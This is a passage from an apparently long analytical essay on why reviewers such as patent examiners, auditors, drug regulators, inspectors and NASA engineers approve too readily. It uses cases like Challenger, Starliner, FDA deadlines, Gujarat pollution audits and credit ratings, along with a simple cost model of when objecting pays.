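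Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, argued in 2001 that examining every application closely would waste money, because few patents ever matter enough to be fought over and the courts can examine those few. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the savings on lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries. But on a fixed budget longer reviews also mean a longer queue, and they don't claim to know the right balance. Their 2020 paper, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, considers giving examiners more time for patents on secondary features of drugs.

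### The hours and quotas now

USPTO has since lengthened the basic allowance, adding two hours to every application in 2010. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that examiners with the least time began receiving more in October 2019. According to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), the standard allowance now ranges from about 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology.

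Promotion still reduces an examiner's time allowance. The standard allowance is for GS-12, and the office divides it by a factor that rises with grade, from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.35 at GS-14. A GS-7 examiner therefore gets roughly 27 to 50 hours and a GS-14 examiner 14 to 26, the same ratio as in the study. For most GS-15 examiners, the office raised the factor from 1.35 to 1.45 in the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

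That year's rules also raised the output an examiner needs for a "fully successful" rating from 95% of the target to 100%. Output below 90% is now unacceptable, up from a cutoff of 88%. Each application is worth two credits. The examiner gets the largest part with the first decision and some with a final rejection, but gets the last part only after allowing the application or after the applicant abandons or appeals it. An examiner who doesn't allow the application therefore has to wait for the applicant to act before getting the rest of the credit.

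Other changes should offset some of the pressure to grant. Quality counts for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%, and now carries the same weight as output. Supervisors must check every first decision by a senior examiner before it goes out, including any claim the examiner has marked as allowable, and they do at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter instead of two. Someone is therefore more likely to notice a mistaken approval. The office had also limited examiners to time credit for one interview per round of examination unless a supervisor agreed to more. Examiners often hold these interviews with applicants after a rejection. *Patent Examiners Again Receive Credit For Extra Interviews* (Kass, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the office had dropped the limit.

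*U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the office's effort to cut its backlog of unexamined applications from 838,000 in January 2025 to under 599,000. The office has required more output and reduced training, and by August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000. Nobody has yet measured how this affects the grant rate, but examiners and others told GAO that these measures could lower the quality of examination and cause staff to keep leaving. The yearly departure rate had already risen from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. These warnings come from people with a stake in the matter, including the examiners' union, but they are consistent with what the earlier study would lead one to expect.

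### Teachers who pass weak students, and clerks who accept the score

Clinical teachers, who supervise trainee doctors and medical students on hospital wards, have complained for decades that they pass people they think should fail. Nancy Dudek, Meridith Marks and Glenn Regehr interviewed 21 of them at the University of Ottawa for *Failure to Fail* (2005). The supervisors believed they could recognise a poor trainee, but mostly what came afterwards stopped them from reporting one. They had not kept records of the trainee's mistakes, or didn't know what to record, and they expected to have to fight an appeal. Some also saw little point in failing a trainee when the programme had no good remedial training.

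The work of keeping records can turn into a burden of proof. A supervisor who decides in the last week that a trainee is unsafe needs notes from the first three weeks, and by then it is too late to write them. Without them, a real doubt looks like one person's impression in an appeal. A supervisor who wants to keep the option of failing someone has to start taking notes before knowing whether they will be needed, even though most trainees are fine.

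These interviews took place at one university and show how supervisors explained their behaviour, not how many weak trainees they passed. Avoiding paperwork may also be easier to admit than avoiding an unpleasant conversation. Later reviews of the research list other reasons for passing weak trainees, including sympathy for them and supervisors' worry about their own reputations.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a questionnaire, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could accept the computer's profile without explanation but had to justify changing it. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz found that clerks changed the profile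 in only about 0.6% of cases, though this figure is hard to interpret. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis.

The duty to give reasons probably contributed to the 0.6% rate, but other explanations also fit. Clerks had little time for each person, some feared trouble with their superiors, and some showed automation bias, trusting the computer to be more objective than they were. The rate may also understate how often clerks disagreed. Clerks entered the answers, so one who disagreed with a profile could have changed them slightly to get another result without overriding anything. As with Utah's warrants, nobody can tell from the rate alone how many profiles deserved changing. Poland did not run a trial that let some offices override without giving a reason, which would have shown how much the requirement mattered.

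### Proving that a launch is unsafe

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers held a teleconference with engineers and executives at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. NASA planned to launch the shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, after a night well below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. They advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

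NASA wanted Thiokol's agreement in writing, so Thiokol was the reviewer and NASA the requester. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and its executives then overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that it had been up to the engineers at the meeting "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, he said, the contractor had to show at a preflight review that its equipment was ready. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, had first opposed the launch and then changed his mind. He similarly said that his team had tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, but couldn't.

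The engineers lacked proof, and by their account this counted against them. The work involved was only a small part of the difficulty, because they had already prepared their charts that afternoon and were willing to keep arguing.

Both men were speaking after the disaster, and Lund in particular had a decision to explain. Marshall's managers denied pressing Thiokol to change its answer. Thiokol also faced pressures other than the burden of proof. The commission concluded that its management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

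In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan draws on documents and interviews to argue that NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept damage to the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Boosters had come back from earlier successful flights with damaged O-rings. Each time, engineers and managers at both organisations examined the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable, until damage that had once alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and she disputes the view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. By January 1986, the accepted position was that the joints were safe to fly, and Thiokol had repeatedly endorsed it.

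The engineers' advice on the eve of the launch contradicted that position. In Vaughan's account, Marshall's managers questioned the engineers as harshly as they questioned everyone, and held them to the usual standard of numerical data. The engineers' case was open to challenge by that standard. The coldest flight had shown the worst leakage of gas past the seals, but a flight at 75°F (24°C) had leaked too, and Thiokol had never before proposed a limit of 53°F.

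Vaughan's work supports Boisjoly's testimony that the engineers had to prove their case, but it gives good grounds to doubt that anyone decided to reverse the rule that night. Years of approvals had already made "safe to fly" the starting point, so anyone who disagreed needed evidence. Shifting the burden of proof this way is less sinister than reversing it deliberately, but harder to guard against, because people can do it without noticing.

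*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, used data from the 23 flights before the Challenger accident. It included the flights without O-ring damage, which the engineers' charts had left out and most of which had taken place in warm weather. At 31°F (about −1°C), the temperature at launch, it estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure of the joints at 13% or more, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

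Nobody on the teleconference had the 13% figure. Even with it, the engineers could not have proved that the boosters would fail, because at that risk the boosters would probably have held. If Thiokol had instead needed to show that the boosters were safe, a 13% risk would have been reason enough to wait for a warmer day.

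## Deadlines and income that depend on a yes

Waiting for a warmer day would also have meant giving up *Challenger*'s launch date. An announced date makes a refusal more noticeable. On a project without one, few people notice if a reviewer's request for more tests adds a month. Once managers have announced a date, the same request pushes it back a month, and everyone who had planned around it learns whose doubts caused the delay.

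Approving carries no such exposure. If the project fails later, several people will have signed for it, and investigators may need years to settle the cause. So as the date approaches, the refusal cost c tends to rise while a, the expected cost of approving something harmful, stays roughly the same. Suppose the reviewer in the model (a = 4, b = 1) would lose 0.5 by objecting a year ahead and 3 by objecting the night before. Their refusal threshold rises from 30% to 80%, so they would refuse a project with a 50% chance of harm a year ahead but approve it the night before. The higher threshold is a problem because reviewers often learn most in the final weeks, when the last test results arrive.

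A project can keep its launch date only if the reviewer approves it, but a reviewer can meet a decision deadline by either approving or refusing. A decision deadline does make it harder to answer "not yet", which is what a reviewer would like to say when something looks wrong and they can't identify the problem. If they have to choose, they may find it easier to approve, because refusing requires reasons they haven't finished working out.

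### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and in return the agency aims to decide by target dates. By 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, though no law required it to meet those targets. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

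Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) whether the deadlines had led the FDA to approve less safe drugs. To compare the timing of approvals before and after the deadlines existed, they used approval times for all drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Of the 97 drugs the FDA had approved since 1993 in the last two months before a deadline, 14% later showed serious safety problems. The figure for 216 other drugs was 3%, the trade magazine MM+M reported.

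FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they couldn't reproduce the result. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and reported that the association held. A few errors could change the result substantially because the numbers are small. 14% of 97 is about 14 drugs, and 3% of 216 is six or seven. If, hypothetically, four of those 14 drugs had actually been approved at some other time, the two rates would have been about 11% and 5%.

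*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a later paper by Carpenter and other colleagues, found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, its panels of outside experts, suggested that the deadlines may have impaired the last stage of deliberation.

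Another possible explanation is that drugs approved near the deadline were riskier from the start, because difficult cases tend to use up the whole review period. Drugs approved soon after a deadline are a useful comparison, since they were presumably difficult too but the reviewers took extra time. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li looked instead at dates that have little to do with how difficult a drug is to review. They found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved in those surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. They think regulators are trying to finish pending reviews. It is hard to see why dangerous drugs would be ready just before a holiday, though companies might still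 time their applications in ways that affect the comparison.

These studies make it fairly likely that deadlines let some bad drugs through. They don't show that the deadlines did more harm than good, because patients also got good drugs sooner, and critics have long accused the FDA of too much caution. Carpenter and his co-authors argue, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that relying more on staffing and less on deadlines would be just as efficient without the added risk. That is plausible, but comparing drugs approved on different dates doesn't test it.

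### When finding a fault means getting home late

The deadline can be as minor as the end of a shift. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied whether the timing of food-safety inspections affects how strict inspectors are. Citing a violation takes time, since the inspector has to record it and may have to explain it to an unhappy manager, so an inspector who cites none can go home sooner.

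Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, and 5.1% fewer when an inspection might prolong their shift, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. Tiredness could explain the first figure, but the second looks more like an effect of the burden of refusing, because it depends on whether that particular visit might run late. Neither figure shows whether inspectors let violations pass or didn't look for them, and the model predicts some of both.

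The effect is modest, and inspectors' strictness also varies for reasons unrelated to their own convenience. In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel report that inspectors cite more violations after visiting a place with a worse compliance record. A citation is also much less serious than a refusal, since the restaurant usually stays open. The case is still useful because the inspectors have so little at stake. Even without threats or payment, they record fewer faults when they are likely to finish late.

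### Starliner before the launch

NASA's investigation of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft describes schedule pressure in a multibillion-dollar program. After retiring the space shuttle, NASA hired two companies in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX's $2.6 billion. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that NASA wanted two different spacecraft so it would still have one if the other was delayed or grounded. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020, but Starliner's first crewed test, with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, didn't launch until 5 June 2024.

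As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of them, and the docking went ahead. NASA brought the capsule home empty in September 2024. The astronauts had left for a mission of eight to 14 days and returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA commissioned an independent team in February 2025 to find out what had gone wrong, and released its 312-page report, with redactions, on 19 February 2026. The team based its organisational findings on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. The fullest account of these findings is The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). The launch date kept slipping, and the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the flight, more than two-thirds of that time, within six months of a scheduled launch.

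If a team believes it will launch in five months, it won't begin an eight-month series of tests, even if the launch turns out to be two years off. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that "persistent proximity to launch" created a high-stress environment, "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and contributed to fatigue. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote to staff in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had created "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

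Some of Starliner's thrusters had failed on both of its earlier flights without a crew, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that the thrusters might face temperatures beyond their qualified limits. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight, and the investigators concluded that it did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". According to Isaacman, inquiries into the earlier flights often stopped at the immediate cause or ended with the problem accepted as an unexplained anomaly.

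The programme also postponed launches repeatedly, as its thirty-odd launch attempts show. A short delay for a specific repair seems to have been acceptable. Saying that the whole propulsion system needed requalifying was probably much harder, because it would have meant giving up any near launch date.

The investigators named three root causes, none of them a fault in a particular part. NASA had supervised the contract too loosely to know Starliner well. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate and left the thrusters operating outside their qualified range. The Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office that managed both companies' contracts, wanted two successful providers, which added to the pressure from the schedule and led the office to accept more risk. Isaacman said witnesses routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

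For a manager in that position, saying no would look like a personal failure, which is a penalty for refusing. But the manager may also sincerely want Starliner to fly, which is closer to capture. Because the same office sponsored the spacecraft and judged it, we can't reliably separate these motives using the interviews.

### Deciding how to bring the crew home

After Starliner docked, NASA then had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it. Technical teams told investigators that they didn't have enough time to evaluate the data before the next meeting. The meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it was the decisive one. Some felt, as the Thiokol engineers had, that they were being asked to show the spacecraft was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe.

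Some interviewees thought "strong personalities" at Boeing and in the Commercial Crew Program presented the data too optimistically, and saw this as lobbying. The investigators wrote that this discouraged dissent. One person said that holding an opposing position felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and others recalled yelling. According to SpaceQ's extract from the findings, people perceived leaders in both organisations as "overly risk-tolerant and dismissive of dissenting views".

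Despite the pressure these accounts describe, NASA refused to bring the crew home on Starliner. It reviewed the flight data, ran thruster tests on the ground and sent the spacecraft back empty.

Unlike at launch, two named astronauts were now waiting in orbit and the thrusters had just failed publicly, which must have made a wrong approval look much worse. Other parts of NASA also had a say. According to the news report *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said these groups disagreed with the Commercial Crew Program. He added that many staff believed the sole aim was to find a way to return the crew on Starliner.

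Above all, NASA could say no to Starliner without stranding the astronauts, because SpaceX's capsule could bring them home. The wish for two providers had pushed NASA towards accepting Starliner, but having a second provider also made it possible to reject it.

The empty capsule landed safely, though one of its crew-module thrusters failed on the way down. Officials said at the time that none of the problems would have prevented a crew from returning safely, and that they did not regret the decision to return it without one, The Space Review reported. Investigators later said that a crew on board would have died if the one remaining thruster for that axis had also failed. The safe landing does not prove that NASA was wrong to refuse. The decision should be judged on what NASA knew in August 2024, when it could not explain the thruster failures well enough to predict them.

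NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, according to its inspector general (NASA OIG). Declaring a mishap would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. Isaacman writes that concern for the programme's reputation influenced the earlier decision not to declare one, even though the costs were about a hundred times the $2 million threshold for the most serious class. The inspector general attributed the delay to ambiguous reporting rules. Both explanations could be true, since a vague rule lets people choose the answer that causes less trouble.

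People gave these interviews after the flight had become an embarrassment, and Isaacman was criticising decisions made under his predecessors. He had also flown twice on SpaceX's competing capsule. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, so he can't have shaped their findings much. The safety panel was kinder at first, and commended NASA's handling of the mission in its annual report on 2024 (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). The interviews are good evidence that people felt pressure to approve, but they don't show how many of the same decisions NASA would have made without launch dates.

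NASA now says it will not fly another crew on Starliner until it has understood and corrected the technical causes. The next flight will carry only cargo. *NASA Boeing committed to Starliner 1 launch despite unclear timeline* (Spaceflight Now, June 2026) reported that the flight could be up to a year away.

### Auditors whom the factory hires

NASA was paying Boeing, so a refusal didn't put NASA's income at risk. In many other reviews, the requester pays the reviewer. Companies pay their financial auditors, factories pay their pollution auditors, and some AI developers pay the outside evaluators of their models.

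When the requester pays the reviewer, refusing puts the reviewer's income at risk mostly because the requester can choose someone else. An auditor usually gets this year's fee whatever the audit finds, but can lose next year's because the client is free to hire another auditor. The FDA is less exposed, since a company can't take its drug to a rival agency and owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves. Critics still said the drug-review fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates, as Harvard Magazine notes.

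In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Ordinarily, each plant picks and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a regulator takes that power away. They randomly assigned plants to keep the usual arrangement or move to a new system, and compared the two groups over two years.

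Under the new system, the plant had no say in who audited it. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at some plants, so an auditor who made up a reading risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The old system was, in the authors' words, "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. If the auditors had been reporting what they measured, some plants would have come out slightly under the limit and others slightly over it. The cluster of readings just under the limit suggests that many auditors started from the answer the client needed. This is close to a pure rubber stamp, because a plant would get much the same report whether it was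 clean or dirty.

Auditors reported more truthfully under the new system, and the share of plants they falsely reported as meeting the standard fell greatly. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement came at least partly from changing the consequences of the job, not only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants then cut their emissions. This is the study's most valuable result, because more accurate reports would be of limited use if the air stayed as dirty. It also supports the model's assumption that requesters submit fewer bad items once reviewers start to catch them, which otherwise rests on indirect evidence from Utah. The effect presumably depended on the regulator being able to act on an honest report, since a plant that faced no consequences for a bad reading would have no reason to spend money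 on filters.

### Why the experiment can't say which change worked

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once. Random assignment and central payment lowered the model's c, because a plant could no longer punish an honest auditor by hiring another. Repeat measurements raised a, because false readings were more likely to be caught. The bonus paid auditors directly for accuracy. The fixed fee may also have made it easier for auditors to afford proper measurements, whereas those competing for clients on price had reason to skimp on them.

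Because plants were selected at random, the package as a whole very likely caused the improvement, but the random selection doesn't show how much each part contributed. The repeat measurements may have caused nearly all of it, in which case a regulator could let plants go on choosing their auditors and check more of the readings. Or the auditors' independence may have caused most of it, and the checks may have been an unnecessary expense.

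The parts may also work only in combination. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no client to please has no reason to lie for the plant, but without repeat measurements they could save a day's work by staying home and inventing a plausible number. With repeat measurements but no independence, an auditor might accept some risk of getting caught in order to keep clients.

An experiment would need at least four groups of plants to separate these possibilities: one with the old system, one with only assigned and centrally paid auditors, one with only repeat measurements, and one with both. Comparing the first year of the Gujarat study with the second gives a hint about the effect of the accuracy bonus, but by the second year the auditors had also had time to learn how the checks worked.

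The findings may not carry over directly to reviews that require more judgment. Gujarat's auditors reported physical quantities that someone else could measure again. When a financial auditor decides whether a company's estimate of its bad debts is reasonable, there is often no second measurement to show that the auditor was too lenient.

### Clients who stay away from strict auditors

Financial auditors in the United States face a similar cost when they give a client bad news, and it seems to extend beyond that client. For many listed companies, the auditor gives an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. An adverse opinion means the auditor found a serious weakness in those controls. The client's managers don't want that published, and they often have a lot of influence over which auditor the company hires.

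Companies often change auditors after an adverse opinion. In *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, Cowle and Rowe (2022) found that audit offices issuing more adverse opinions grew more slowly, even when the analysis focused on clients that had not received one. An earlier draft from 2019 covered 13 years of data from 885 local offices of 358 firms. In the year after an office reported a serious weakness for at least one client, its fees grew by about 8% less than they otherwise would have, according to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*. That was in addition to the fees lost from criticised clients who left.

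If this is right, a refusal can cost an auditor more than one client's fees, because other companies hear about the opinion and conclude that the office is difficult. Eric Lohwasser's research suggests that existing clients also react to disappointing earnings. Companies whose reported earnings fell just short of analysts' expectations were more likely to fire their auditors, according to Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023). An auditor who had accepted slightly more flattering accounts might have kept the job.

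Neither study assigned strict auditors to companies at random. An office in a struggling region could easily have more clients with weak controls and also less new business, without either causing the other. Cowle and Rowe also measure what honesty costs an office, so their evidence that the incentive exists is stronger than their evidence that offices become dishonest in response.

### Whether reputation keeps paid reviewers strict

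People often reply that reputation solves this problem on its own. An auditor's signature is worth buying only if investors trust it, so a firm that approves anything will eventually lose its clients. In the model, reputation adds to a, and if that addition is large enough, it outweighs the business lost by refusing.

Cowle, Rowe and Caleb Rawson found that the four largest audit firms change their behaviour after negative news coverage, especially where clients have problems like those in the news. They describe the press as a watchdog, according to the University of Arkansas' *Study Finds 'Big 4' Auditing Firms Respond to Negative News Coverage*. But Cowle also says firms must weigh appeasing current clients against protecting their reputations. Concern for reputation doesn't always outweigh the client's wishes.

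If a local audit office drops a lucrative client, its own partners lose the income, whereas the damage to reputation from approving bad accounts spreads across the whole firm and may come after those partners have retired. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002 after Enron's accounts proved to be false. Its collapse shows that a ruined reputation can destroy a large audit firm, and that this risk had not been enough to make the people handling Enron refuse to approve the accounts.

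Credit ratings allow a better test. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. They used to sell their ratings to investors, who wanted accuracy. In the 1970s they began charging borrowers, who wanted high grades and could choose which agency to hire.

Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares how the two agencies rated the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, as measured by higher expected fees or weaker credit quality. This is good evidence that who paid affected the ratings,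 even at agencies with decades of reputation to protect. It doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P may have been too harsh before.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the mortgage crisis for the US government, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees may not have caused all of these wrong ratings. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country at once, and an honest reviewer using them would have made many of the same mistakes.

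But a bad model can't explain why an agency would overrule it mostly in one direction. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) and found that a leading agency frequently departed from its main model in ways that made the AAA portion larger. The securities with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

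Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and S&P went up and became worse at predicting default. Competition could in theory improve ratings, since investors could favour whichever agency had the best record, but borrowers choose the agency, which probably explains the result. A new competitor gives a disappointed borrower somewhere else to go, so an agency can lose business over a low rating straight away, while investors may need years to discover that a high one was undeserved.

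The penalties came years after the financial crisis, and the rating agencies survived them. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Both are still among the three agencies that dominate the business. Regulations had long required many investors to use ratings from recognised agencies, so customers who no longer trusted them often had to keep using them.

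## Reviewers who can object but cannot stop anything

An auditor who gives an adverse opinion may lose clients, but investors at least get to read the opinion. Other reviewers become just as unpopular when they object, and the project goes ahead anyway.

How much an objection achieves depends on which of four levels of power the reviewer has. A reviewer who can only comment gives an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore. A reviewer with the power to delay can hold up a project temporarily, for instance by asking for another test. One with the power to escalate can force someone more senior to make the decision. A reviewer with standing to veto has recognised power to stop the project.

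On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers could only comment, while Thiokol itself had something close to a veto, since NASA wanted its agreement in writing. A patent examiner's rejection is often a delay rather than a veto, because the applicant can refile. A reviewer's title seldom shows which grade of power the reviewer has, and a "safety board" at an airline or an AI company might have any of the four.

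### Formal and real authority

Even a reviewer's official rank can be a misleading guide to how much control they have. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). In their model, a subordinate recommends a project and a superior can always overrule the recommendation. Either may or may not learn what the possible projects are worth. A superior who learns this picks the project they like best, but one who doesn't is better off approving the recommendation, because they might choose something worse themselves and the subordinate's favourite is, on average, good for the superior too.

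If the superior understands a decision with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate's recommendation determines the outcome with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose the superior has time to understand one decision in five, and the subordinate understands nine in ten. The subordinate then effectively makes 72% of the decisions (0.8 × 0.9), although the superior could have overruled every recommendation.

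A superior loses real authority when they have too much to oversee, when the decision is urgent, or when they share the oversight with other superiors. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is finished.

A veto is worth little to someone who can't tell when to use it. But a reviewer who can only comment can still decide the outcome if the person with formal power knows little and trusts the reviewer. An engineer who tells a mayor that a bridge is about to collapse has no power to close it, but few mayors would keep it open.

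The superior in this model faces no penalty for refusing, so ignorance alone can make approval automatic. Some loss of control can also be worthwhile, because subordinates who expect their proposals to be approved put more effort into finding good projects.

### What an ignored objection costs

A reviewer who does understand the problem still has to decide whether to speak. In the reviewer's model from earlier, let h be the chance that an objection stops the item. Staying silent costs the reviewer pa on average. Objecting costs c whether or not anyone listens. If the objection succeeds, the reviewer also risks the penalty b for stopping something harmless, and if it fails, they still face the expected cost pa. Objecting is cheaper than silence when

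p > (b + c/h)/(a + b).

This is the earlier refusal threshold with c divided by h, so having less influence has the same effect as a higher refusal cost. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the reviewer objects above a 30% probability of harm if objections always succeed, 40% if they succeed half the time and 60% if they succeed a quarter of the time. If they succeed less than one time in eight, the reviewer stays silent even when certain of harm.

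When everyone with doubts makes the same calculation, the minutes show unanimous agreement. A manager who reads them later can't tell which people agreed and which had given up.

The formula assumes that an objector whom managers overrule suffers as much from the harm as someone who said nothing. A written objection may instead clear them of blame, depending partly on whether anyone keeps it and looks for it after an accident. If it clears them completely, even an objection with no chance of succeeding is worth making when the probability of harm is above 12.5% (c/a). That is lower than the 30% for a reviewer with a veto, because a reviewer who can't stop anything can't be blamed for stopping something harmless. Powerless reviewers may then object to almost everything, and managers may learn to ignore them. Reviewers who care about the harm itself will still suffer from it, even if nobody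 blames them.

In January 2003, foam from the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank hit its left wing during launch. NASA engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but managers turned the request down. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, had already asked for images through ordinary channels. He drafted an email calling the refusal the wrong answer but never sent it. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. Sending the email would have exposed him to trouble for a small chance of changing the decision. The damaged wing failed on re-entry and all seven astronauts died, though nobody knows whether images would have saved them.

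### NASA's technical authority

In its 2003 report, the board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. By the time shuttles flew again in July 2005, NASA had set one up under its chief engineer. Senior engineers in the new organisation controlled technical standards and decided whether to waive them. NASA later divided the role between engineering, safety and crew health. Each group has its own route to NASA's administrator, so a programme manager can't end a disagreement just by overruling the group. The groups' power is mainly to escalate objections, though control over waivers is closer to a veto.

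Its limits showed in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching *Discovery* before NASA had fixed another piece of foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their case and decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objection but accepted the decision, partly because of that refuge. *Discovery* landed safely in July, which doesn't show who was right. But unlike Rocha's email, their objection had reached the person in charge, who had to take responsibility for going ahead.

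The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence of the technical authority's effect. NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 flights through *Columbia*'s last, and none in the 22 that followed. If the danger had stayed the same, the chance of no further losses would still have been about two in three. NASA also modified the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit, so those changes could explain any improvement. NASA's refusal to bring the crew home on Starliner is also weak evidence, because another spacecraft was available.

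Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated the new arrangement in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005). In many runs the arrangement kept risk low for a long time, but in others it gained influence and then lost it. One danger was that success would make safety seem like a solved problem, and money and attention would go elsewhere. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about NASA and were not measured at the agency.

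### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it in the United States. The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees, known as authorised representatives or unit members, can refuse to find that a design or aircraft meets the rules. Formally, this power is close to a veto, but Boeing pays these employees and usually wants them to approve.

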